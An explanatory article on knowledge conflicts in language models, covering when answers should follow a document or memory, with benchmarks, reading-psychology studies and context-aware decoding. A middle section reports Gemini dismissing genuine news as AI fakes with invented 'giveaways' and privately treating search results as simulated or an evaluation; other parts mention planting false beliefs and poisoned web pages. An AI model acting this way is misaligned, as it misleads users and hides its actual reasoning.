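# When an AI model should trust the document in front of it over what it already believes

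## What happens when a document contradicts a model's memory

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, write text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. When a model answers a factual question, it can draw on its context or its memory. The context is all the text in front of the model, including the user's message, uploaded documents, search results and the output of other tools. Memory, also called parametric knowledge, is what the model learned in training and can state without a document. Often the two agree, or only one of them contains an answer. When they support different answers to the same question, researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

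### One prediction, two sources

Training leaves a model with a large set of fixed numbers, called weights. To answer a question, the model uses those weights and the context to calculate a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The document in the context and the memory in the weights both affect these probabilities, and the design has no separate step for comparing them.

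Given the prompt "The capital of Hungary is", a model will probably continue with "Budapest", which must come from its weights because the prompt names no city. If a prompt instead states falsely that "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for the capital of Poland, the model gives some probability to London, from the context, and some to Warsaw, from its weights. Both examples come from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), which compared such pairs of probabilities in 31 openly available models, none larger than 32 billion weights. Changing only the wording of the question could shift these probabilities by tens of percentage points, which is a reason to be wary of describing any model as simply trusting or distrusting what it reads.

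A model's memory stops at its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Spain beat Argentina, the 2022 champions, in the 2026 men's World Cup final, but a model whose training data end in 2025 will still name Argentina as champions. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives another example, in which a model remembers Andy Jassy as chief executive of Amazon Web Services, while a newer document names Matt Garman, who started in June 2024. But the cutoff is a poor guide to what a model knows about earlier events. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested several models on 1,825 questions about events from before the cutoff, without giving them any document. GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 correctly and DeepSeek-V3 answered 749.

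Retraining a model is expensive, so developers commonly keep its answers current with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches passages relevant to the user's question from the web or a private collection and puts them in the context before the model answers. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) noted that ChatGPT already did this with Bing and Gemini with Google Search. Retrieval fills gaps in the model's memory but doesn't change its weights, so conflicts between the passages and what the model learned in training are inevitable, as *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) points out. The search can also return mistaken or satirical pages, which is presumably why Google's AI summaries once recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza.

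### What it means to say that a model believes something

To tell whether a document contradicts a model's memory, researchers first have to find out what the model remembers. The standard method is to ask it the question without a document and record its reply, called the closed-book answer. In practice, saying that a model "believes" Paris is the capital of France means that it gives this answer closed-book and keeps giving it when the question is reworded, whether or not it has any inner experience.

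*FutureBench* relies on one closed-book answer per question, which keeps the test easy to repeat, but a single answer may be a lucky guess. Researchers have therefore devised stricter checks. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) measures the strength of a memory by how consistently a model answers several paraphrases of the question. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) started with 150 advanced questions in health, psychology and economics. They dropped a few that did not suit a plausible conflict, then kept only the 86 that every model in the study answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

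Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, added a different check. They asked each model for an answer and a short supporting passage, and used a second program to confirm that the passage supported the answer. Then they gave the model its own passage as evidence and asked again, since a model with a firm belief should repeat its answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4 changed its answer 3.9 percent of the time, and Vicuna-33B, an open model, 16.6 percent. The researchers discarded those cases.

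The stability of a model's answer is useful evidence that the answer is correct, though on some subjects the evidence is rather weak. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a neutral sentence in front of a question, such as a remark that artists may release an EP in any year before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They sampled 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, and scored consistency as 1 minus the distance between the two sets of answers, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. More consistent answers were more often correct. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the consistency score separated right from wrong answers at 0.917 for arithmetic word problems but only 0.597 for high-school statistics.

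Models can also be consistently wrong. When Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023 without giving it any documents, it got 48.7 percent of one set of factual questions wrong and almost never declined to answer. They kept such errors in their data because a model's weights store mistaken beliefs just as they store correct ones. In one case, a model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*. The producer was Otto Preminger, and the passage that contradicted the model was right.

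A model can use a claim from its context without believing it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) look for three signs of belief: the model applies the claim in loosely related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. They wrote instructions meant to convince Llama 3.3 70B of false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The model generally applied the claims in tasks, but it often dropped them when challenged and still represented them differently from things it knew. Further training on tens of thousands of invented documents often produced something much closer to belief.

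Sometimes a model has no belief for a document to contradict. When a prompt named a false author for a book, the smaller models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested almost never answered with the true one. But many of these models could not name the true author even without the false statement, so their answers don't show that they trusted the prompt over their own memory.

### Three kinds of conflict

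The survey by Xu and colleagues divides knowledge conflicts into three kinds:

- **Context against memory.** A document supports one answer and the model's training another, as with the head of Amazon Web Services.
- **Document against document.** Two passages in the context disagree. Liu and Roth cite a finding that 25 percent of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google bring back conflicting evidence. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) separates six types, among them misinformation, differences of date and differences of perspective.
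- **Memory against itself.** The model answers differently when the same question comes in different words. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces this mainly to contradictions in the training data.

This section covers conflicts between context and memory, but conflicts within memory and within the context also affect them. A model with inconsistent memories of a fact has no firm belief for a document to contradict, and a page of search results may support the model's memory in one paragraph and contradict it in the next.

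Xu and colleagues name two main causes of conflict between context and memory. Either the world has changed since training, in which case they take the document to be right, or someone has put misinformation into the context, in which case the document is wrong. Luo and colleagues add ordinary errors in documents that users supply in good faith. These conflicts are hard to resolve because an update and a falsehood can look the same to the model, as fluent text that disagrees with what it learned.

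### The original test: swapping the answer

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) shaped research on this problem with a method called entity substitution. The method starts with a question, its answer and a passage containing that answer. Software picks out questions whose answer is a person, place, organization, date or number, then replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with a different one. For example, one passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, and the altered version replaced Germany with Taiwan. The researchers then asked the model whom the United States fought in the First World War and checked which country it gave as its answer.

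They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. Replies fell into three groups: the original answer, the substitute, or something else. From these they computed a memorization ratio,

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitutes. Suppose a model gives the original answer on 30 of 100 altered passages, the substitute on 50 and something else on 20. The ratio is 30/80, or 0.375. The 20 other replies drop out of it, so it needs reading alongside them.

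The weakness of the method is that an altered passage may read implausibly. Longpre and colleagues graded samples of their own passages for fluency, and 84 percent passed when the new name was of the same type as the old one, against 98 percent of the originals. But they were checking whether the new name fitted grammatically, as Taiwan does, not whether the passage was plausible. Xie and colleagues gave an example of what such a check can miss, an altered passage that read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. Everything around the swapped word still pointed to the old answer, so it is hard to tell whether the model was relying on memory or responding to the inconsistency in the text. When Xie and colleagues had a model write a coherent false passage from scratch, models that had resisted the word-swapped version were highly receptive to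 it.

Most later tests have followed that approach. Lai and Huang give each question three passages of similar length in the same news style: one supports the true answer, one supports a false answer, and one leaves the question open. Constructed tests like this show what a model does when a conflict arises, but they can mislead about how common conflicts are. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in text that real systems retrieve and that synthetic datasets overstate their impact.

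These tests also depend on a view of what the model should do. For Longpre and colleagues, the ideal model answers "Taiwan" because the passage gives that answer. Lai and Huang count only the true answer as correct, whatever the passage contains, so they would score "Taiwan" as a failure.

### Four documents and two errors

Four documents show why neither scoring rule suits every case.

The first is a true news report of an event after the model's training cutoff, such as Spain's victory in the 2026 final. The model's memory is out of date.

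A staff handbook might require employees to take their lunch break before 11 a.m., which conflicts with almost everything a model has learned about offices. When the question is about that employer, the model should still trust the handbook, because the employer makes the rule.

Someone may plant a false claim on a web page, such as a maximum daily dose for a common drug that is ten times the real figure. In this case the model's memory is right, and repeating the claim could hurt somebody.

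The last example is a school exercise that begins "Suppose Paris is not the capital of France" and has pupils work out what would follow. The premise is false, but nobody is claiming it is true, so correcting it would not help a pupil with the exercise.

Leaving the exercise aside for a moment, a conflict can end in four ways:

| | Model follows the document | Model rejects the document |
|---|---|---|
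| **Document is right** (news report, handbook) | Correct | **Under-deference** |
| **Document is wrong** (planted web page) | **Over-deference** | Correct |

Over-deference means following a wrong document when the model's memory was right. Under-deference means rejecting or misreporting a correct document because it conflicts with the model's memory. Both definitions depend on the closed-book answer, which is the answer the model gives without the document. Neither term applies when memory and document are both wrong, because choosing either one gives a wrong answer.

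Other researchers use different names for much the same pair of errors. Wu and colleagues call them context bias, the probability of a wrong answer when the document is wrong and the closed-book answer was right, and prior bias, the probability of a wrong answer when the document is right and the closed-book answer was wrong. *HealthContradict* (2025), which tests biomedical questions, calls them vulnerability to misleading context and over-reliance on parametric knowledge. A fair test has to measure both because, as Wu and colleagues observe, a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score on a test made up only of false ones.

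The table omits some possible responses. A model can decline to answer, or give an answer found in neither the document nor its memory. It can also follow the document while telling the user that the document contradicts what it learned, and Luo and colleagues argue that this disclosure matters as much as which side the model chooses. The exercise about Paris doesn't fit the table either, because its opening sentence is neither a correct nor an incorrect report.

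Xu and colleagues sorted the existing remedies for such conflicts by the behavior each aims at and found that the aims contradict one another. Four views about what a model should do roughly match those aims. The first is that a model should answer from the document, because people supply documents in order to have them used. The second is that it should keep its well-founded beliefs unless it sees strong evidence against them. The third is that it should weigh each source by its likely reliability and combine the two; *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) defends a recent version of this view. The fourth, which Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, is that the task and the user should decide, with the model laying out both answers where the choice is unclear.

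## How human readers handle texts that contradict what they know

Psychologists and education researchers studied conflicts between text and memory long before anyone could test language models for them. Much of the early work came from science teaching. Children arrive at school with their own ideas about heat, light and motion, and many of these are wrong and conflict with their textbooks. Other researchers used stories and news reports that contain false statements. They found that readers sometimes hold on to a mistaken idea and misremember a correct text, and sometimes pick up a falsehood from a text even though they knew the right answer.

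### When old ideas override a text

In *Prior Knowledge Activation and the Comprehension of Compatible and Incompatible Text*, Alvermann, Smith and Readence (1985) gave 52 sixth-graders, all average readers, two science passages from existing texts, one about rattlesnakes and one about sunlight. Preliminary tests had shown that the rattlesnake passage agreed with what such children already knew, while the sunlight passage contained information that contradicted it.

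Before reading each passage, some of the children recalled what they knew about the subject, and for the rattlesnake passage they wrote it down. The other children read without doing this. Afterward, all of them wrote down what they could remember of the passage, took a multiple-choice test and filled in a questionnaire about the session.

The preparation made no difference on the rattlesnake passage, but on the sunlight passage the children who had prepared did worse, because they let what they already believed override what the passage said. The effect appeared in both general and content-specific measures of comprehension.

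Both groups presumably held similar ideas about sunlight, so the harm came from having just recalled them. This is awkward for teachers, who often start a lesson by asking pupils what they already know.

This experiment was small and used only two passages, which differed in more than whether they agreed with the children's beliefs. A 1987 study of fifth- and sixth-graders found no effect of the prior-knowledge condition. The sunlight result therefore shows that activated knowledge can override a text, but not how often this happens.

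Wrong ideas can also interfere with comprehension when nobody has prompted readers to think about them. Among 99 third- and fifth-graders who read about the cycle of day and night, those whose own explanation conflicted with the scientific one recalled less of the text and drew more invalid inferences from it. They also formed new misconceptions, similar to the patchwork explanations that developmental psychologists often hear from children.

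### What a misconception changes during reading

Recall tests measure only the end result of reading. Researchers study the process itself by asking readers to think aloud or by timing them on each sentence. Two experiments with undergraduates at the University of Minnesota used both methods with texts about Newton's laws of motion.

The students first took a 30-question test of mechanics, and the researchers classed anyone who scored 60 percent or less as holding misconceptions. Each student then read two texts of about 550 words: an ordinary textbook explanation and a refutation text, in which the writer states a common misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct view.

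In the first experiment, 80 students said what they were thinking after every sentence they read. Those with misconceptions linked sentences, paraphrased them, drew on their own knowledge and checked their understanding about as often as the others. But they made fewer correct inferences per text (an average of 7.5, against 13.9) and more incorrect ones (3.8, against 0.5). One reader, for example, concluded that inertia is the force that changes an object's motion. When the students later wrote down what they remembered, those with misconceptions recalled about 11 statements per text and the others about 14.

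In the second experiment, 60 other students read silently while a computer timed each sentence. On the ordinary text, students with misconceptions spent no longer than the other students on the sentences that stated Newton's laws, even though the laws contradicted their beliefs. On the refutation text, they spent 252 milliseconds per syllable on those sentences, compared with 148 for the other students. In their review *Discourse updating*, Richter and Singer cite this contrast as evidence that refutation texts make readers notice a conflict.

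The poorer recall is harder to interpret. Students who score badly on a mechanics test both know less physics and hold more false beliefs about it, and either could make a physics text harder to remember. The think-aloud results are stronger evidence that false beliefs play a part, since a reader who merely lacked knowledge would have little reason to make seven times as many wrong inferences. People can apparently read a text that contradicts them at a normal pace and with normal care, and still keep their old idea.

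### Understanding a text without believing it

Much of the theory behind these experiments goes back to the psychologist Walter Kintsch, who distinguished between representing what a text says and representing the situation it describes. As Richter and Singer explain it, a reader forms three representations of a text. One holds the exact wording and fades quickly. Another holds the ideas the text directly expresses. The third, the situation model, lasts longest. It combines the text with the reader's own knowledge to represent the people, places and events described.

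In one experiment, people read a story in which a bear is older than a hawk and the hawk is older than a wolf. Afterward they were faster and more accurate at confirming that the bear was older than the wolf, which they had never read, than at confirming either sentence they had read. Memory for the wording can't explain this, so they must have put the animals in order of age, with the bear and the wolf furthest apart.

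None of these representations has to be a belief about the real world. A reader can report a text accurately and still reject it, just as a historian can explain how the planets move in a medieval astronomer's system, and work out what that system predicts, without thinking that the sun circles the earth.

The tests in the sunlight experiment measured what the children had understood and remembered of the passage, so a child who followed it but disagreed with it could still have done well. The children who had recalled their own ideas lost track of what the passage said. People can therefore under-defer to a text because they haven't understood it, without deciding to reject it.

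Kintsch's model of comprehension suggests how a misconception could shape a reader's understanding of a text that contradicts it. A reader who meets the sentence "The turtle ate lettuce" automatically calls up associated ideas, some useful (turtles are herbivores) and some irrelevant (turtles walk slowly). The ideas with the most connections to one another and to the text then stay active, while the rest fade. A misconception about the text's subject has many such connections, so it is likely to stay active and become part of the reader's picture of what the text describes.

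Readers can also set their ordinary knowledge aside when a text calls for it. In one experiment that Richter and Singer describe, people read that a character picked up a lorry and carried on down the road. When the story was realistic, their eyes lingered just after the word "lorry". The delay disappeared when the character was the Incredible Hulk, presumably because readers were checking the sentence against what they knew about the Hulk's strength. The school exercise that begins "Suppose Paris is not the capital of France" depends on a similar ability.

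### How readers check what they read

In reading research, validation is a reader's continuous checking of new text against the earlier text and prior knowledge. Much of this checking appears to be automatic. In one kind of experiment, participants read a sentence one word at a time, at about 300 milliseconds per word. Occasionally the word TRUE or FALSE appears, and they press the matching key. The sentence is irrelevant to this task, yet people are slower to press the key for TRUE after a false sentence such as "Computers have emotions". Brain recordings provide similar evidence. Dutch participants, who know that Dutch trains are yellow, showed a brain response typical of an inconsistency when they read that the trains are white.

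A false sentence often conflicts with the surrounding text as well as with the reader's knowledge, which makes it hard to tell which conflict the reader has noticed. Van Moort (2022), in *What you read vs. what you know*, separated the two with 80 short texts on well-known historical subjects. Each text had four versions, in which a target sentence was either true or false and, independently, either fit or clashed with the sentences before it. In the text on the Statue of Liberty, the target sentence said either that the statue was delivered from France to the United States or that it was not. The sentences before it described either a successful lottery and a finished statue or money troubles and delays, and all of them were historically correct.

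Fifty-eight Dutch university students read the texts one sentence at a time. Their average reading times for the target sentence, in milliseconds, were roughly as follows.

| | True target | False target |
|---|---|---|
| **Fits the earlier text** | 2,000 | 2,240 |
| **Clashes with the earlier text** | 2,170 | 2,450 |

Conflicts with the earlier text and conflicts with the students' own knowledge both slowed reading, and neither changed the effect of the other. Only conflicts with knowledge still slowed the students on the following sentence, which took 2,799 milliseconds after a false target and 2,647 after a true one. Students with more working memory, the capacity to hold and process information over a few seconds, lost less time on false targets, but working memory made no difference for conflicts with the earlier text. Van Moort concludes that the two kinds of checking probably work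 somewhat differently.

The instructions given to the students affected their checking surprisingly little. For half of the texts, they wrote down one thing they knew about the subject before reading, much like the children in the rattlesnake and sunlight experiment. For the other half, they wrote a summary afterward. Having to write a summary made them read more slowly throughout, but the extra time they spent on false or clashing sentences stayed about the same.

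Van Moort, Koornneef and colleagues (2022) then varied the reader's goal in *Validation processes and reading purpose*. They had 120 undergraduates read 40 texts of the same kind. Some read for general comprehension, without knowing that a test would follow, while others were told to memorize the content for a test. Everyone took a recognition test the next day. The goal affected overall reading times, but they found no evidence that it changed the checking itself. Students who had read for study generally remembered the target sentences better, except for sentences that clashed with the earlier text.

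One theory that van Moort and colleagues discuss would explain this pattern by splitting validation into two steps. Noticing an inconsistency is routine, takes little effort and doesn't depend on the reader's goals. Resolving it is slow, and readers do it only when they have the motivation and mental resources, for instance by looking for evidence or working out how the claim could be true. A reader may therefore notice that a sentence contradicts what they know, read on, and never decide whether to believe it.

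Richter and Singer describe validation, in which readers check a text against what they know, as a partial protection against false information. They warn that it can backfire in readers who hold misconceptions or strong beliefs. Such readers may find a correct text implausible and fail to build an accurate picture of what it says. Richter and Singer speculate that validation may even help misconceptions persist.

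### Picking up errors from stories

Experiments with fiction show that false statements can mislead readers even when they know the truth. Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues (2003) had people read short stories containing both correct and false facts. For example, one version of a story might say that sailors use a sextant to navigate by the stars, while another would say they use a compass. The participants then answered general knowledge questions. Those who had read false statements accepted more of them as true than people who hadn't, and many said they had known the false answer before the experiment, even though they also remembered quite well that the statement had been in the story.

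This is hard to reconcile with a clear separation between what a story says and what the reader believes. Richter and Singer favor a hybrid view, in which information from a story joins the reader's general knowledge but the reader also remembers its source. A person can then recall where a claim came from and still rely on it.

Marsh's experiment did not establish what each participant knew beforehand, so some of the errors may have concerned facts the participant had never known. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues measured prior knowledge by asking participants general knowledge questions two weeks before they read the stories. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. The stories contained errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb, and participants took a second knowledge test after reading them.

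Participants gave the story's wrong answer to about one fifth of the questions they had answered correctly two weeks earlier, and to about one tenth of those they had answered correctly with high confidence. Fazio and colleagues interpret these errors as intrusions: the story's answer came to mind during the test, though participants still had the original knowledge. A person could therefore know that Edison invented the light bulb and still answer Franklin. If this interpretation is right, the effect could be temporary. Marsh and colleagues found a smaller effect when they delayed the test by several weeks, but another team found no such decline.

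Readers appear to notice at least some errors that contradict what they know. In 2008, David Rapp tested whether readers miss such errors, using stories about historical events such as George Washington's election as the first president of the United States. Readers took longer over a sentence saying that Washington was not elected than over the correct version, so at some level they had noticed the conflict. The delay was shorter when the story had built up suspense by describing Washington's doubts and thoughts of retirement, so a story can apparently make readers check less without stopping them from checking altogether.

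*Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge* reports that when researchers presented stories more slowly, readers later reproduced more of the errors, perhaps because they used the extra time to absorb the story rather than question it. Having readers mark whether each sentence contained an error reduced the effect. Similarly, in a 2014 study by Rapp and colleagues, described by van Moort and colleagues, readers who had to correct or highlight mistakes as they went relied less on misinformation afterward than readers who read only to understand.

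These findings fit the two-step account of validation. Readers with a general aim, such as studying for a test, can pass over a conflict, but those who must judge every sentence have to resolve it. Judging every sentence is impractical, though, because people don't read novels or newspapers that way for long.

Bringing the right knowledge to mind before reading does not reliably protect people from a text's errors. In the experiments in *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, adults who had recently studied the correct facts were less likely to pick up the errors in the stories, but those who had retrieved the same facts from memory gained no such protection. Activating prior knowledge even hurt the children who read a true text about sunlight.

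In another 2014 experiment by Rapp and colleagues, participants relied much less on inaccurate statements from a fantasy story than on those from a realistic one. Readers are evidently more inclined to apply information from a story to the real world when the two are similar.

### Refutation texts and the persistence of old ideas

Refutation texts are the best-studied remedy for a reader's misconceptions. A refutation text about climate change might begin with the view that global warming has only natural causes, explain why this is a misconception, and then present the evidence for human causes. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Noah Schroeder and Aurelia Kucera combined 44 comparisons of refutation texts with ordinary ones, covering 3,869 participants. The refutation texts had an average advantage of 0.41 standard deviations, a moderate effect that would lift a student from the middle of a group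 to about the 66th percentile.

Refutation texts help first by bringing the old idea and the new one to mind at the same moment, which researchers call co-activation. *Cognitive processes in comprehension of science texts* examines the role of co-activation using a computer model of reading, think-aloud data and reading times. An ordinary text may state the correct view without reminding readers of their old idea, so they have nothing to compare it with. This probably explains why the Minnesota students with misconceptions read straight past Newton's laws in the ordinary text. Drawing on Sinatra and Broughton's review, *Bridging Reading Comprehension and Conceptual Change in Science Education*, Richter and Singer add that a refutation text also supplies a plausible alternative, which gives readers who notice the conflict a way to resolve it.

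Recalling an old idea hindered the children in the sunlight experiment but helps readers of refutation texts, presumably because a refutation text says outright that the idea is wrong. The children had no such warning, and their preparation did not distinguish their correct ideas from their mistaken ones.

Research on news reports shows most clearly why an alternative explanation matters. In a 1988 experiment, participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet. For some participants, a later message said that the closet had actually been empty. These participants remembered the correction accurately, yet they blamed the paint and gas for the fire as often as people who never saw the correction. Another team later found that a correction worked better when participants also learned of possible arson. People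 seem to prefer a discredited explanation to none, and without another cause, the paint and gas were the only explanation of the fire.

Explaining a false claim to oneself further strengthens belief in it. In a 1980 experiment, participants read case studies suggesting that a firefighter's willingness to take risks was related to job performance. The researchers then told them that the cases were fictitious. Participants who had written an explanation of why the relationship might exist were more likely to keep believing in it.

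A successful correction has to keep the old idea from returning, and there is some direct evidence that explanations do this. In one experiment, people read that Albert's shoes were buried under magazines and laundry. Some also read an explanation for the mess, that Albert had just moved into the apartment. Immediately afterward, they all had to decide whether "messy" was a real word. Those who had read about the move responded more slowly, which suggests that the explanation had suppressed the idea of messiness. They also took longer to read a later sentence in which Albert behaved messily, as if they no longer expected it. Saying only that Albert was usually neat, and that this was an exception, did not slow their reading of the later sentence.

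Explanations also help readers set aside outdated facts within a story. Readers who learn that a character, Mary, used to be a vegetarian still hesitate when she orders a cheeseburger, so the outdated fact continues to influence them. If the story adds that she gave up vegetarianism on a doctor's advice, they no longer hesitate.

Richter and Singer describe the psychologist Michelene Chi's classification of misconceptions by how much else a person would have to change to correct them. A direct refutation often corrects a single false belief, but a child who thinks the earth is flat has to replace a whole model, including ideas about gravity, the seasons and day and night. The errors that are hardest to correct put something in the wrong category, as when students think of heat as a substance rather than a process. Telling these students they are wrong achieves little, because most of what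 they know about heat depends on the mistake.

In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, Butler, Fazio and Marsh found that, perhaps surprisingly, people were more likely to correct errors they had been confident in than errors they had been unsure of. They asked people science questions, recorded how confident they were in each answer and then gave them feedback. Confident errors were still more likely to be corrected a week later, but by then some of them had come back, which suggests that the feedback had suppressed the old answers for a time without erasing them.

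## The case for answering from the document

The children who read about sunlight had a correct text in front of them but lost track of it because of what they already believed. Having a model answer from the document is meant to prevent the same failure. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) states the view that the answer should come from the passage, whether the passage reports recent events, holds information only the user has, or contradicts a fact the model learned.

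One reason to answer from the document is that it can contain information from after the model's knowledge cutoff, even from the same day. A document is also easier to correct, since a developer can replace an outdated page in minutes without retraining the model.

Many of the facts people ask about were never in the training data. No amount of training on public text would teach a model one employer's lunch hours, what a patient said at yesterday's appointment or what a contract signed last week requires. *CL-bench* (2026), a test of how well models learn from material they are given, describes the knowledge gained in training as static and argues that models also need to learn entirely new knowledge from the context and apply it.

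An answer from a document is also easy to check. If a model reports that a contract requires 30 days' notice, the user can look for the clause. If the model has mixed in something it remembers, the user can't find that part in the document and may not realize it came from elsewhere. Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues warn in *DisentQA* (2022) that users have less reason to trust an answer when they can't tell which source it came from.

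Finally, the person who supplied the text usually had a reason for choosing it. A lawyer might upload the other side's brief, believe half of it is false, and still want an accurate summary. A summary that quietly fixed the errors would leave the lawyer unprepared for the arguments in court. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to software that extracts notes from medical conversations, which should record the symptoms a patient reports even if they conflict with medical knowledge. Kintsch's distinction between representing a text and believing it also applies, since a faithful summary of a false brief makes no false claim about the world.

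### Three models that denied the news

Three incidents from late 2025 and early 2026 look like models refusing to accept a true report. Only one of them clearly is.

On January 3, 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked several chatbots why the United States had done it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." According to passages quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, it added that Maduro was still in power and suggested that sensational headlines and social media misinformation had caused the confusion. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

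WIRED called such errors expected, because the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism argued in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) that the cutoff didn't fully explain the error. When the Tow Center asked the same question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT had failed to search the first time. Chatbots don't search for every question, because searching is slow and uses a lot of computing power.

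ChatGPT therefore had no news report to reject. Its context contained a question that presupposed the capture, and it answered from memory. The incident is a good argument for fetching documents, but it gives little evidence of how ChatGPT treats them. ChatGPT's reply on January 5 suggests that it follows news reports once they are in its context.

In the second incident, in November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model's training data apparently ended in 2024, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. According to BusinessGhana, Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, but Gemini called them AI-generated fakes and listed the supposed "dead giveaways". Karpathy then realized that the model's search tool was off. With the tool on, Gemini found the same headlines, accepted the date and apologized.

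This is a clear case of under-deference, though it is just one conversation in an unusual setup. Gemini's answer depended on how the evidence reached it. It dismissed the headlines when a user pasted them in and accepted them when its own search found them. Some suspicion of screenshots is reasonable because they are easy to fake, but Gemini also invented signs of forgery in genuine images.

In the third incident, in February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro, with search on, who led the US Department of War. It correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its displayed reasoning it described the search results as suggesting "alternate reality or satire" because they carried dates in 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. In its reasoning on another question, about the vice president hosting a talk show from the White House, it called the results "almost certainly simulated" and planned to answer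 as if they were true. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case from the model's first weeks, when it treated a nonfiction newsletter about AI as fiction set in 2025 in its reasoning.

Gemini would get a perfect score on a test that checked only its answers. It used claims it did not treat as true, much as the Llama model applied false claims about baking and then dropped them when challenged. This only wastes time on a simple question, but it could do more harm in longer work, where a model that mistakes the news for a hypothetical scenario might add forecasts or invented details to it.

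A complaint from May 2026 resembles the Karpathy incident. In a Microsoft support forum post titled *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, Coleman (2026) wrote that four months after the capture, Copilot had dismissed links and screenshots of news stories about Maduro as not real. This is one user's account, and Coleman doesn't mention whether Copilot could search or open the links.

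### Amplifying what the document adds

Researchers who hold this view have developed ways to make models follow documents more closely. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, context-aware decoding, which changes only how the model picks each word, not its weights.

In one example, LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, received a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, it answered "Two", which was correct before 2022.

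Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next word a raw score. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice, with and without the document, and combines the scores:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with document − a × score without document

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and at a = 0 the model behaves as usual. As an invented example, suppose the model scores the two answers as follows.

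| | With document | Without document | Adjusted, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Three" (document)** | 2.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| **"Two" (memory)** | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The document has already raised the score of "Three" by 2.0 and lowered that of "Two" by 0.5, but "Two" still scores higher. The formula adds the same changes again, which takes "Three" to 4.0 and "Two" to 2.0, so "Three" now scores higher. If these were the only possible answers, the probability of "Three" would rise from 38 to 88 percent. With these scores, any value of a above 0.2 changes the answer.

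Shi and colleagues set the strength of the adjustment, a, to 1 for conflicts between document and memory and to 0.5 for summaries. On passages altered by entity substitution, the largest LLaMA model they tested gave the passage's answer 9.6 percent of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7 percent with the adjustment. In one family of models, the gain on conflicts grew with model size, perhaps because larger models have more memory to override.

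The formula has no term for whether the document is true or whether it conflicts with the model's memory. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) makes a similar criticism. The adjustment can therefore cause errors when document and memory agree. For example, a passage might say that Budapest is the capital of Hungary and also mention the city of Debrecen. Budapest might score 5.0 with the passage and 4.5 without it, because the model already knew the answer, while Debrecen scores 4.0 with the passage and 1.0 without it. Ordinary decoding picks Budapest. With a = 1, Budapest gets 5.5 and Debrecen 7.0, so the model gives a wrong answer that neither the passage nor its memory supported.

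Lee and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on six open models with between 1.7 and 14 billion weights. It raised the average score on altered passages from 60.3 to 68.1 out of 100, but lowered it on ordinary passages from 74.7 to 72.6. On those averages, the method improves the overall score only if more than about a fifth of passages contradict the model's memory. Augenstein found that such conflicts are rare in real retrieval, which suggests that the method would lower many systems' scores.

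Factorized contrastive decoding compares the full prompt with two altered versions, one that tells the model to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, and one that keeps the original instruction but swaps in an unrelated passage. Swapping the passage changed the model's predictions far more than reversing the instruction did, but the instruction's effect was more concentrated in cases where the passage conflicted with the model's knowledge. The method therefore amplifies the instruction's effect twice as strongly as the passage's. This raised the score on altered passages by 7.2 points and on ordinary ones by 0.8, so most of the benefit on altered passages is possible without lowering scores on ordinary ones.

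### Training models to follow the document

Changing the decoding makes every answer slower because the model must run two or three times for each word. Training can instead adjust the model's weights so that it favors the document.

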